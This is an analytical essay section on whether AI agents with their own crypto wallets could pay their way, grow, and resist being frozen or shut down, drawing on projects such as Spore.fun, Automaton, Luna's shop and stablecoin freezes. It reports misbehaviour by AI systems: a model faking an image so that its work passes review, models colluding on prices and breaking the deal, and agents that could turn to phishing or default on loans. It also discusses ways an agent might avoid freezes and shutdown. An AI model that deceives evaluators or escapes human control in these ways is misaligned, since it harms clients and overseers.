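In April 2026 the law firm Burwick Law filed a class action in New York over the ElizaOS project. According to Cryptoast's *ElizaOS : Le fondateur déclare le token « mort » après un procès*, the plaintiffs claimed that the project had falsely presented itself as a fund run by an independent AI, when its founder, Shaw Walters, and other insiders controlled it. They also objected to the exchange of old tokens for new ones, which raised the supply from 1.1 billion to 11 billion and, they said, gave 40 percent of the new supply to insiders. If the old holders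 received all the rest in proportion to their holdings, someone who had owned 1 percent of the old tokens would have received 0.6 percent of the new ones.

Walters announced in August 2026 that the token was "completely" dead and that the project's foundation was dissolving. The team had spent the rest of its treasury on a settlement. He called the plaintiffs' demand ridiculous but said the team couldn't afford to fight it. Token holders will get no buyback, while Walters keeps the rights to the software and plans to continue developing it.

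Because the case settled, no court decided whether the AI ever chose an investment, and the signatures on the blockchain don't show it either.

Most tokens did badly, though few fell as far as ai16z's. Shen and colleagues followed 275 tokens linked to AI and blockchains from April 2025 to September 2026. Their combined quoted value fell from $18.05 billion to $11.48 billion. Only $236 million of that loss came from the 80 tokens that stopped trading, so nearly all of it was due to falling prices among tokens that kept trading. Funds and DAOs with an AI in a governing role are a small part of this market. Shen and colleagues classified 855 projects, of which ten described agents as taking part in governance. Excluding one large general-purpose blockchain, the other nine had a combined value of $50 million.

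### Spore.fun, where agents had to pay or die

Maxwell imagined in 2011 that a program could pay its own hosting bill and start copies of itself. Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the team at the enclave company Phala launched on December 25, 2024, tried something similar with language models. An agent on Spore.fun goes through these steps:

1. It starts up in a secure enclave, issues a memecoin on pump.fun and opens an account on X.
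2. It posts jokes, announcements and replies to attract buyers for its token, and pays for its computing from its treasury.
3. If all of its tokens together reach a value of $500,000, its software creates a child with slightly changed settings, such as how often to post.
4. If it doesn't reach that value within a set time, for example 14 days, it shuts down, and any money left goes into a shared treasury.

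Hu and Rong studied the project in early 2025. They collected 17,232 posts by the original agent, almost all of them replies to other accounts, and traced the tokens on the Solana blockchain. They also held two hour-long interviews with core developers.

The agents reproduced as planned. The original agent had two children, called Adam and Eve, and later generations had six, four and one members. By May 18, 2025, all thirteen descendants had stopped running, but the original was still active. It had $114,072 in its wallet, and its token had a total quoted value of $1.1 million.

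Trading bots known as snipers did much of the damage. They watched the public wallets that paid for new launches, then bought a child's token in the same block it appeared in. This left ordinary buyers little at a reasonable price and wiped out an entire generation. The developers hastily wrote a defense that spread each launch over seven candidate tokens. Legitimate buyers complained, so the developers wrote another that abandoned any candidate with suspicious early trading. The agents had not found either solution themselves, which supports Buterin's 2013 prediction that such programs would need human help when conditions changed.

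Hu and Rong give more weight to what they call self-determination. Adam and Eve began with identical code, but after about two weeks Adam posted that it wanted no human involvement in its offspring, while Eve welcomed suggestions from people. Eve's line was to set aside fixed shares of its treasury for running costs and for its parent. These differences are weak evidence of settled preferences, because a language model with a different message history will often produce different opinions. The study also describes how trolls made an agent repeat an insult by sending it the phrase many times.

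Nearly all the money in Spore.fun came from people who bought memecoins, since the agents had little else to sell. Letting agents reproduce when their tokens are expensive selects for agents that excite speculators, and such agents can fail together when speculators lose interest. Hu and Rong mention a "meme-coin winter" among the pressures. They don't report the agents' income alongside their computing bills, so the survivor's $114,072 is evidence that it had attracted money but not that it was covering its costs.

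### Automaton

Conway Research's Automaton, released in February 2026, drops the requirement to issue a memecoin. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports that its developer, Sigil Wen, announced Automaton as the first AI to fund its own existence, improve itself and copy itself without human help. According to the project's documentation, it "stops existing" if it cannot pay.

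An automaton starts with a wallet that somebody funds, and uses stablecoins to pay for servers and access to a language model. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and does less, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. An automaton with money to spare can pay to create a child automaton, which gets its own wallet and instructions.

The mechanism requires an automaton to earn money but gives it no way to do so. An automaton with $50, costs of $2 a day and no customers lasts 25 days, or somewhat longer if it economizes. There appears to be no published evidence that any automaton has covered its costs from customers' payments for a sustained period. Wen argued that AI is held back by a lack of permission rather than a lack of intelligence, because the internet assumes that its users are human. If that were the main obstacle, we should by now see some profits from agents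 that already have wallets and servers.

Buterin objected instead that the project increased the distance between people and the AI systems they are supposed to correct, which he thought was bad for the world. He also doubted that the agents were as sovereign as Wen claimed, since they rely on models run by large, centralized companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Alpha Arena

An agent that trades doesn't have to find customers. In October 2025 the firm Nof1 started Alpha Arena, a contest in which six language models each traded crypto derivatives with $10,000 of real money. The models received the same market data and could borrow to make larger bets. After a little over two weeks, their accounts stood as follows:

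| Model | Return | Final balance, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% | $12,200 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% | $10,500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% | $6,900 |
| Grok 4 | −45% | $5,500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% | $4,300 |
| GPT-5 | −63% | $3,700 |

Together the accounts fell from $60,000 to about $43,000, a loss of 28 percent. Two weeks of trading with borrowed money is too short to separate skill from luck, and a single well-timed bet could have changed the accounts' ranking.

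Nof1 held another season on US stocks in late 2025, with several variants of the rules. An early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 reportedly made about 12 percent on average and was the only entrant to finish with a profit, so the first season's winner didn't repeat its success. Models have improved a lot since then, so these losses are weak evidence of how a current model would do.

No agent supported itself in either season, because Nof1 put up the money, paid for the computing and owned whatever remained. To support itself, an agent would have to earn more from trading than it spent on computing, while competing with professional firms that have faster data and cheaper credit.

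### Botto sells art

Botto has a longer record of sales than any of these agents. The German artist Mario Klingemann and a group of software developers launched it in October 2021. Each week the program produces thousands of images and shows a few hundred to the members of a DAO, who vote for their favorites. The DAO auctions the winning image as a token that records its ownership, and the votes influence what the program makes next.

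Buyers had paid more than $4 million for its work by the end of 2024. An auction at Sotheby's that October brought in about $351,600. The first few pieces, sold at the height of a boom in digital art tokens, brought in over $1 million of the total. Some of those buyers probably hoped to resell at a profit, but they all received a picture for their money.

Botto's members decide what happens to the money it earns. At first, the proceeds went toward buying and destroying Botto's own token. Under later rules, members who vote get part of the income, and the rest goes to a treasury that pays for the program's upkeep and development. Botto therefore reinvests some of what it earns, but people select the product and could vote to take a larger share of the income.

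### Payments from software to software

An agent could also support itself through thousands of tiny sales to other programs. x402, a protocol that lets a server require payment before answering a request, leaves a public record of these sales. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured x402 payments across all of Base. The analytics firm TRM Labs covered three blockchains, while Shen and colleagues looked at a single contract that many payments bypass.

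| Source | What it covers | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | One contract on Base, to September 1, 2026 | 432,913 | $130,171 |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, over 280 days | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| TRM Labs | Base, Solana and Polygon, since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |

The average payment in TRM Labs' count is about 26 cents, and most are much smaller. On Base, 87 percent of payments were between a hundredth of a cent and 10 cents, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), an article on a report by the analytics firm Chainalysis. The largest category was answers from language models, which cost perhaps 2 cents for a question or 8 cents for a piece of code. Data and search services came next.

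Many of these payments were not ordinary purchases. Ling and colleagues classify 21.2 percent of the payments on Base as fictitious and another 63.8 percent as transfers within a group of linked addresses. If the two categories don't overlap, the remaining 15 percent or so, about 20.5 million payments, were between parties with no visible link. A payment on Base costs less than a cent to make, so someone who wants a service to look popular can cheaply produce a million of them. Ling and colleagues conclude that the number of payments measures how easy they are to manufacture.

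Totals in dollars can be inflated too. On December 4, 2025, the contract that Shen and colleagues examined handled $103,687, about four-fifths of the dollar total in their record. Someone had sent $9,997 through a chain of addresses that halved the sum at every step. If each half moves on likewise, three rounds of splitting turn $10,000 into $40,000 of recorded payments without any new money. In March 2026, the contract's busiest month, it handled 240,098 payments worth $326 in total. By August it handled only 1,098.

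a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* gives an estimate of genuine spending across x402 for one 30-day period. The reported volume was $24 million, of which $3 million could be found on blockchains. Lucas Shin, an analyst at Artemis Analytics, then removed wallets that paid themselves or passed money in circles, and $1.6 million remained. a16z crypto is the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm and invests in this industry, so it had little reason to choose a low number. Visa's *Agentic Payments* likewise leaves identified self-dealing and tests out of its totals.

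Some of the remaining purchases are clearly useful. In one of a16z crypto's examples, sales teams have agents that pay automatically for information about potential customers. But the agents spend money the teams give them, and a company receives it. An ordinary script with no language model can also pay through x402, so a genuine purchase may not involve an AI agent.

### How much came from customers

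Botto's $4 million is the clearest example of income from a product, and it took more than three years to earn. Some x402 sellers also have real customers, although the records don't show how many of those sellers are agents that keep their own earnings. Andreessen's grant, the tokens sent to Truth Terminal, the demand for ai16z and the money in Spore.fun were all gifts or speculation. Alpha Arena and Lobstar Wilde began with their backers' money.

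The sale of donated Fartcoin in January 2025 brought in $25 million, nearly half the value of all the x402 payments that TRM Labs counted on three blockchains. If about half of that x402 total is genuine, as in a16z crypto's 30-day sample, the sale roughly equaled the value of all the genuine purchases software made from other software in that count.

An agent can't count on that kind of windfall. Truth Terminal was the first such bot to become famous, and its imitators have had to share the attention. Shen and colleagues found that the total quoted value of the median token in this field was $5.2 million in April 2025 and $234,397 in September 2026. Part of the drop reflects a wider search that picked up more small projects, but new tokens were also arriving much faster than money to buy them.

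## When capital run by an AI could sustain itself and grow

An AI agent still has to pay for its computing when no human holds the key to its wallet. The argument about capital that grows for no one assumes that an AI can run assets for less than they earn, and that those assets then outgrow owned capital for long enough to matter. Most agents with wallets have been funded by gifts, speculation or their backers' money, so their history is weak evidence for either assumption. One can still calculate what an agent would have to earn and compare that with how AI systems perform at paid work.

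### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains and spends the resources for its own operation, and plans and acts through digital interfaces, without people having to stay involved. They describe four levels of independence:

1. A tool-assisted agent can browse the web, write code and carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts and pays its bills.
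2. An economically self-sustained agent controls its own money and earns enough to cover its costs. It still runs on one host, which can shut it down however much money it has.
3. A replication-persistent agent has copies on several hosts, so no single host can end it.
4. A fully self-sovereign agent can also change its methods and code when prices, rules or customers change.

Self-perpetuating capital requires the second level. An agent reaches it when

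$$\mathbb{E}[R] \ge C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the revenue it can expect over some period. The costs on the right are for running the language model (inference), outside tools, hosting, transaction fees, and failed attempts. Suppose an agent earns $30 a day and pays $15 for inference, $3 for tools, $4 for hosting, $1 in fees and $5 for failures. It has $2 left. If it fails twice as often, it loses $3 a day.

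An agent can meet this condition on average and still go broke. An agent that is paid $3,000 every three months and spends $25 a day makes a profit, but if it starts with only $1,000, it runs out of money after 40 days, before the first payment arrives.

Qu and colleagues cite the AI company MiniMax, which says its M2.5 model costs about $1 an hour to run under certain configurations. An agent running nonstop would therefore cost about $168 a week. They also cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about 10 cents a post. At $1 an hour, that agent would have had about $32 left for tools and other expenses. The earnings are self-reported and cover only one week, and Qu and colleagues expect such opportunities to decay as platforms change their rules and defenses.

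### Living off work

The evidence on freelance work is better. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of them jobs that professionals had already done for clients. The projects include animation, architecture, product design, audio editing and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

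In 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six of the projects, or 2.5 percent. Professionals had charged $1,720 for those six and $143,991 for the whole set, so Manus did 1.2 percent of the work by value. Many agents handed in corrupted files or unfinished work. One common failure was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Scores have since risen quickly. By October 2026 Scale Labs, which runs the index with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25 percent (51 projects) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.83 percent (50 projects). Part of the rise since 2025 comes from more generous conditions. The original spending limit was $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, newer agents can spend $50, or $150 for the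 expensive Claude Fable 5, and a second agent criticizes their work before they hand it in.

The index measures whether an agent can do the work, not whether it would make money, but the spending limits allow a rough estimate of profitability. An agent that attempts every project, succeeds with probability $p$ and earns $v$ per success breaks even when $pv$ is at least the cost of an attempt. The average project was worth $600, but the six that Manus completed were worth about $287 each, so the table uses both prices.

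| Agent | Success rate | Income per attempt at $600 | Income per attempt at $287 | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $24 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $45 | $150 |

An agent that always spent up to the limit would at best break even with Opus 4.8 and lose money with Fable 5. Actual costs are lower, because the limits were set so that most projects would finish below them. At Opus 5.5's success rate, an attempt would bring in $61 to $128, so an agent that kept its average cost below $61 would make a profit at either price. On this measure, AI systems went from clearly unprofitable to borderline in about a year.

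However, the calculation leaves out much of what a freelancer does. The agent doesn't have to find customers, the projects come with a complete brief, and the index excludes work that involves talking to the client or working in a team. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that tasks like these are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can do a whole job. A real client would also stop hiring an agent whose work was unusable four times out of five.

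An agent could avoid that by accepting only jobs it does well. Suppose it finds a type of job that pays $200, costs $50 to attempt and succeeds 80 percent of the time. It would make $110 per attempt on average. Such jobs probably exist, since agents have done well at sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts. A job's length is little help in finding them, because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the index aren't lower for jobs that take humans longer.

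The agent would also have to recognize its own bad work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators, and the judge accepted 17.9 percent of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while humans accepted 6.25 percent. At most about a third of the work the judge accepted would therefore have satisfied a client. In one case GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its actual 3D model was crude. Human evaluators averaged 11.4 minutes per project, which would cost about $8 at $40 an hour. A real check would take longer because the evaluators had a professional's version for comparison, but it would still be cheap for a business that employs people.

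### Running a business for profit

Running a business includes work that the index leaves out, and AI systems have so far lost money at it. The startup Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026 and put Luna, an agent based on Claude, in charge. Luna received $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna orders the goods, sets the prices and plans the shifts.

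Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), citing other German media, reports that just over $60,000 remained after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI alone had cost about as much. That left nothing for wages, stock or rent, which was $7,500 a month, or $37,500 in total. It isn't clear whether the AI bill came out of the $100,000. If Andon Labs paid it separately, the experiment lost nearly $60,000.

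Luna made some simple mistakes, such as charging $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. The founders also had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labor law. They say they are testing AI management rather than trying to earn retail margins. A new shop run by a person could easily lose money in its first five months too, but it wouldn't have an AI bill as large as its revenue.

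An AI-run café in Stockholm has the same problem. On most days it records fewer than ten purchases, and on many days its AI manager, Mona, costs at least as much to run as the café takes in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

An online business did no better than the shop in a short test. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes 24 hours in which an OpenAI model controlled a computer, $350 and a phone app with 61 users. The model made some useful changes to the code, then spent much of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app gained five users and earned nothing. The business's cash fell by about $100, and Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447. One day is too short to judge a business, but this one, like the shop and the café, had trouble finding people who would pay.

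Agents can also hire people for tasks they can't do themselves. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a website where agents can pay people to do physical work. An agent that hires people could accept more kinds of jobs, but it would also have to pay their wages.

### Living off an endowment

An agent doesn't need customers if it starts with enough money. Running nonstop at $1 an hour costs $8,760 a year, and $219,000 invested at 4 percent after inflation would cover that. In general, an agent with yearly costs $c$ and a return $r$ needs capital of $c/r$.

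| Cost of running the agent | Cost per year | Capital needed at 1% | At 2% | At 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 an hour | $876 | $87,600 | $43,800 | $21,900 |
| $1 an hour | $8,760 | $876,000 | $438,000 | $219,000 |
| $10 an hour | $87,600 | $8.76 million | $4.38 million | $2.19 million |

An agent that only looks after investments could also run for far fewer hours. At $1 an hour, one hour a week costs $52 a year, which $1,300 invested at 4 percent would cover. The $25 million that Truth Terminal's managers reportedly got for part of its Fartcoin would earn $1 million a year at that rate, enough to run 114 agents nonstop. An AI can therefore break even much more easily by owning assets than by working, if somebody gives it the capital first.

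A fund of exactly $c/r$ spends its whole return, so it doesn't grow. It is also unstable. With costs of $8,760 and a steady 4 percent return:

- A fund that starts with $300,000 grows to about $795,000 in 50 years.
- A fund that starts with $219,000 stays there.
- A fund that starts with $200,000 runs out after about 62 years, because it spends a little of its capital each year and then earns less.

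If the $219,000 fund loses 30 percent in its first year, it has $153,300 left and runs out about 31 years later. An agent could respond by running less often, as Automaton does when its balance falls. A fund still needs considerably more than $c/r$ to survive bad years.

A return of 4 percent after inflation is a demanding target for investments on a blockchain, and each of the main ones depends on something outside the agent's control:

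- Staking ether paid 3 to 4 percent in 2024, according to DL News, but it pays in ether. An agent that owes its host dollars can lose more from one fall in ether's price than it earns in ten years of staking.
- Lending stablecoins pays well when traders want to borrow and poorly when they don't. The lender also loses money if a hacker finds a flaw in the lending contract.
- Tokens backed by government bonds pay roughly what the bonds pay, less a fee. If that comes to 4 percent and inflation is 2.5 percent, the real return is 1.5 percent, and the agent needs $584,000 instead of $219,000. A company has to hold the bonds, and it may accept only customers who can prove who they are.
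- Supplying tokens to an exchange earns fees that depend on how much people trade, and changes in the tokens' prices can cost the supplier more than the fees bring in.

The 25 DAO treasuries that DL News studied earned only about 1.4 percent on their invested money, before inflation. The DAOs put little effort into earning more, so an attentive AI could probably do better.

### How long it would take to matter

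A fund that covers its costs could remain tiny forever. To matter to the economy as a whole, it has to grow faster than everyone else's wealth.

Let $s$ be the fund's share of all wealth. The ratio of the fund to everything else is $s/(1-s)$. If the fund grows faster than the rest by $d$ a year, that ratio is multiplied by $e^{dt}$ after $t$ years. The time needed to get from a share of $s_0$ to a share of $s_1$ is therefore

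$$t = \frac{1}{d}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{s_1/(1-s_1)}{s_0/(1-s_0)}\right].$$

Suppose the fund starts with $50 million and the world's total wealth is $500 trillion, a round number for illustration. The fund then holds one ten-millionth of that wealth. The table shows how many years it needs to reach three larger shares.

| Target share of all wealth | Growth advantage of 3% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
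|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 384 years | 115 years | 23 years |
| 10% | 464 years | 139 years | 28 years |
| 50% | 537 years | 161 years | 32 years |

The size of the advantage matters far more than the size of the starting fund. With a 10 percent advantage, starting with $5 billion instead of $50 million saves only 46 years. Growing from almost nothing to a 1 percent share also takes longer than growing from 1 percent to half, so people would have a long time to notice such a fund before it was large, unless its advantage was enormous.

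An advantage of 50 percent a year is plausible for a small fund. A trader who notices a recurring price difference between two exchanges might double $10,000 in a year. But such opportunities are limited in size. If one yields at most $5 million a year, that is a return of 50 percent on $10 million but only 0.5 percent on $1 billion. To keep its advantage for 23 years, the fund would need to keep finding opportunities that grow as fast as it does.

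Copying could speed up growth at the start. If the blogging agent saves $32 a week and needs $320 to start a copy of itself, it can start one every ten weeks. If every copy does as well, the number of agents doubles every ten weeks and reaches 32 after 50 weeks. Together they would publish 64,000 posts a week and compete for the same readers. A group of agents can survive if new copies start faster than others disappear, but copies add to its wealth only if each one earns more than it costs.

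### The risk of losing everything

The calculation so far assumes that the fund never has a disaster. Suppose instead that each year it has a 5 percent chance of total loss, because somebody steals the key, a contract fails or a government seizes the money. The chance that a single wallet survives $t$ years is then $0.95^t$. That is 31 percent for 23 years, about 0.3 percent for 115 years, and about 3 in a billion for the 384 years that a fund with a 3 percent advantage needs.

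Many separate wallets would fare differently. If the money is in 1,000 wallets and the losses are independent, about 50 wallets disappear in the first year and the other 950 keep growing. The total is very unlikely to drop to zero, but the losses reduce its average growth by about 5.1 percentage points a year. (The natural logarithm of 0.95 is −0.051.)

| Growth advantage before losses | After losses | Time to reach 1% of all wealth |
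|---|---|---|
| 3% | −2.1% | Never |
| 10% | 4.9% | 237 years |
| 50% | 44.9% | 26 years |

Owned wealth is also lost to theft and bankruptcy, but its average growth rate already accounts for those losses. Wallets without an owner may well face a higher risk of loss, since there is no owner to call the police or an insurer.

Splitting the money among many wallets to spread risk also adds costs. If a fund divides $50 million equally among 1,000 wallets, each holds $50,000. At $1 an hour, running a separate agent nonstop for each wallet costs $8.76 million a year, or 17.5 percent of the fund. Running each agent for one hour a week costs only $52,000 a year, but then the agents can do little more than hold ordinary investments. One agent could manage all the wallets, but anyone who tricked it could empty them all.

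The losses may also be correlated. Wallets that rely on the same enclave design, stablecoin or language model could all fail on the same day.

### Whether saving everything gives an advantage

The most natural source of a growth advantage is that a fund without an owner never spends its returns on anyone. Suppose all capital earns a return $r$. Owners reinvest a fraction $b$ of it, and they also save some of their wages, which adds $w$ a year as a fraction of their wealth. The fund's advantage is then

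$$d = r - (br + w) = (1-b)\,r - w.$$

If capital earns 6 percent and owners spend half of that, savings from wages worth 2 percent of people's wealth each year cut the fund's advantage, $d$, from 3 percent to 1 percent. At that rate, the fund needs about 1,150 years to reach 1 percent of all wealth. If returns then fall to 2 percent, $d$ becomes −1 percent and the fund's share shrinks, even though it saves everything it earns.

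Returns might fall as capital grows, because a second machine usually adds less than the first when the number of workers stays the same. But if AI lets software and robots do the work themselves, extra capital also adds labor, and returns could stay high for a long time. Wages might also fall, leaving people less to save. If the return were 20 percent, and owners saved nothing from wages and still spent half of their returns, the fund would grow 10 percentage points faster than their wealth.

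But owners with a return of 20 percent would probably not spend half of it, which for someone with $10 billion would be $1 billion a year. If they spent $50 million instead, their fortune would grow only half a percentage point more slowly than the fund. The fund would outgrow the savings of people who live off them, but the richest owners, and companies that pay no dividends, would nearly keep up with it. Very high returns could therefore concentrate wealth in the fund, these owners and these companies without the fund ever holding most of it.

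### Competition from other agents and from owned firms

A fund could also grow faster by earning more than others do. The main objection is that other people can run the same AI. If one agent earns $600 for a job that costs it $50, a second agent can offer to do it for $500 and a third for $400. The price keeps falling until it is barely above $50, and clients get nearly all of the benefit. Qu and colleagues expect agents that copy themselves cheaply to turn some kinds of intellectual work into a commodity. Mazeika and colleagues measure the gain to clients as "autoflation", the percentage by which the cheapest successful AI reduces the total cost of a set of projects.

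Competition leaves a positive return on capital, so an agent with an endowment still earns what other investors earn on the same assets. But competition removes the extra profit from being good at something, because soon everybody is equally good at it. The second-level agent can then survive on its work but can't grow quickly from it.

Sellers could try to avoid this by agreeing on prices. In a simulation by Andon Labs, three AI models ran competing vending machines and could email each other under false names. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Copies of a single model might keep such a deal better than these three models did, but an outside seller could still undercut them.

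Owned firms also have some advantages. They can pay a person $8 to reject bad work before a client sees it. They can sign contracts, join freelance websites that check identities, and raise money by selling shares. Xu points out that an agent starts with no assets to offer as collateral, and suggests that it could offer its reputation, which would suffer if it didn't repay a loan. This works only while the reputation is worth more than the debt. An agent whose reputation would bring in $5,000 of future profit has a reason to default on a $10,000 loan and start again under a new key.

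The company that supplies the language model may also take a large part of the income. Luna's AI bill was about as large as its shop's revenue. An agent that depends on one company's model pays whatever that company charges, so even if the agent has no owner, some of its income goes to that company's shareholders. Openly published models limit this, since several hosts can offer the same model and compete on price.

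One reply to the objection is that an agent with no shareholders can charge less, as Mike Hearn argued for self-owning taxis. But lower prices leave it less to reinvest, so it can rarely both win customers this way and outgrow its rivals.

Another reply is that computing gets cheaper. If the price drops from $1 to 10 cents an hour, an agent with an endowment needs only a tenth of the capital to survive. The drop does much less for an agent's profits from work, because its competitors' costs also fall and they lower their prices.

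Qu and colleagues also reply that an agent can keep adapting by moving to a new niche when the old one is no longer profitable. But to grow faster than owned firms with the same model and more money, it would have to find new niches before they do. An agent that needs no human approval might move first. This would matter most in trading, where a few seconds can decide who makes a profit, but trading firms already let software act without human approval.

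The most worrying reply is that an agent can earn some income mainly because it has no owner to punish. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for revenue may find that spam, phishing or other illegal business pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. They expect training in legal and ethical limits to make this less likely but not impossible. Agents that do legal business might still avoid taxes that their competitors pay. If an owned fund earns 6 percent a year and pays a quarter of that in tax, an untaxed fund with the same investments keeps 1.5 percentage points more each year. Owned firms can't safely copy either advantage, and an agent keeps them only as long as nobody can stop it or take its money.

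## Who can still freeze, take or shut down ownerless capital

The argument's fourth premise is that no outsider will freeze the assets, take them or stop the AI. Outsiders' ability to interfere matters more here than their right to do so, and an AI depends on many outsiders even when no human holds the key to its wallet.

Suppose only an AI holds the key to a wallet with $600,000 of USDC and $400,000 of ether. The AI runs on a rented server and pays a company for access to a language model.

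### Companies that issue stablecoins

Circle can freeze the $600,000 without knowing the key. It controls a list of blocked addresses in the contract that records USDC balances. If the AI's address is on that list, the AI can still produce a valid signature for a payment, but the contract rejects the transfer. Tether, which issues the largest dollar stablecoin, USDT, can also destroy the tokens at a blocked address and issue new ones to somebody else.

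An issuer that controls a token's contract can freeze the token even when it is held in another contract that nobody can change. When the US Treasury blacklisted Tornado Cash in August 2022, Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC at Tornado Cash's addresses, though nobody could change the service's pools.

The largest freeze so far followed a theft from Binance, the biggest crypto exchange, on October 29, 2026. Hackers took about $6.3 billion, most of it in 20 minutes. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which relies on the analytics firm TRM Labs, reports that Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after the main theft, and that Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. Tether, however, says it acted within 30 minutes. The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026) reports that Tether later put its total at nearly $1.57 billion. Together, the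 two companies froze more than a third of the stolen money. The hackers still had about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them.

The amount Tether has frozen has grown quickly. Tether reported a running total of $2.9 billion in 2025, and The Defiant reported more than $4.4 billion in April 2026. After the Binance theft, Tether put the total at more than 7 billion USDT, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*. Circle doesn't appear to publish a comparable total.

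The law firm EMM Legal's guide *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* states that Tether has unblocked only 3.6 percent of the addresses it has blocked, and that it destroyed more than half of the USDT frozen in 2025. To recover frozen tokens, a person has to prove ownership, which can take years of police work and court orders in several countries. If an AI's wallet has no legal owner, nobody can do this, so a freeze would probably be permanent.

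The AI could avoid freezes by holding only ether, if it accepted the swings in ether's price. It may also escape notice, since an issuer has to learn of an address and decide to block it.

Customers can put some pressure on that decision. Fortune (2026) reported that after a hack of the exchange Drift in April 2026, one marketer swapped $45,000 of USDC for USDT to reward Tether and punish Circle for their responses. Drift also switched to USDT. But the supply of USDC on Solana, the blockchain involved, fell only slightly the next day.

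### Exchanges, hosts and model providers

An exchange holds its customers' coins and can refuse to hand them over. Binance, which has 335 million registered users, stopped all withdrawals after the theft and said it expected to resume them within 48 hours. Exchanges also usually have to check their customers' identities. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) identifies the conversion of crypto into ordinary money as one of the few points where outsiders can still exert control.

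The AI might never use those places. Allen and colleagues note that financial regulators have mostly concentrated on them, while an agent with its own keys can pay other agents directly. But the AI can avoid them only if everyone it needs to pay accepts crypto. Xu points out that centralized cloud companies require human payment methods, and imagines agents that buy even their electricity directly from producers, though a power company could still refuse to sell to them.

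The host can switch off the AI's server at any time. If the key exists only there, all $1 million is then stuck.

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents that outlive the people they work for, claims that agents can already escape this dependence. It cites a service that sells access to open language models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account, and it describes the agents of Spore.fun as running with no human able to stop them. Their history gives little support for that, since the original agent's descendants all stopped within months and the developers had to step in twice. A service that doesn't require an account can still stop selling. Having many sellers helps an agent only if it can find another and switch to it before its money or its server is gone.

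A model provider can close an account. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned a criminal who used Claude to extort money from at least 17 organizations. But the provider sees the text an agent sends and may not know that a wallet is involved. It also can't cut off an agent that runs a published model on its own server.

### Validators

Validators are the computers that propose and check new blocks on Ethereum. They choose which transactions to include, so they could leave out the AI's payments. Many block producers left out Tornado Cash transactions after the sanctions. At the peak in November 2022, nearly 80 percent of new blocks came through software that excluded transactions with the sanctioned addresses.

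Those transactions still went through. If four out of five blocks exclude a payment and a new block appears every 12 seconds, the payment takes a minute on average instead of 12 seconds. To stop it completely, most validators would have to reject every block that contained it, including other validators' blocks.

Freezing or taking funds is easier on a smaller blockchain. In May 2025 hackers took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on a blockchain called Sui. Sui's validators refused to process payments from addresses that held about $160 million of the stolen money. They then voted for a software change that moved that money without the hackers' signatures. On Arbitrum, a security council froze the ether from the Kelp hack on its own.

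### The DAO and the fork

Ethereum's users once reversed a theft too. In April and May 2016, The DAO sold tokens for about 12 million ether, then worth about $150 million and about 14 percent of all ether. Its token holders were to vote on which projects to fund.

On June 17, 2016, before The DAO had funded any projects, a hacker exploited a mistake in its contract. When a member withdrew money, the contract sent the payment before reducing the member's balance. The hacker used a second contract that, on receiving each payment, triggered another withdrawal before the balance changed. The hacker took 3.6 million ether, worth around $50 million.

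The DAO's code had allowed every payment to the hacker, and somebody claiming to be the hacker published a letter arguing that the ether was legally theirs. But The DAO's rules kept the stolen ether in a separate contract for several weeks, which gave everybody else time to respond.

Developers first planned to have miners, who then did the work of today's validators, block payments from that contract. They dropped the plan when researchers found that attackers could use it to clog the network. They then planned to change the balances directly. A new version of Ethereum's software would move The DAO's ether, including the hacker's share, into a contract from which members could withdraw one ether for every 100 tokens. Such a change is called a hard fork because computers running the old and new versions stop accepting each other's blocks, which splits the blockchain.

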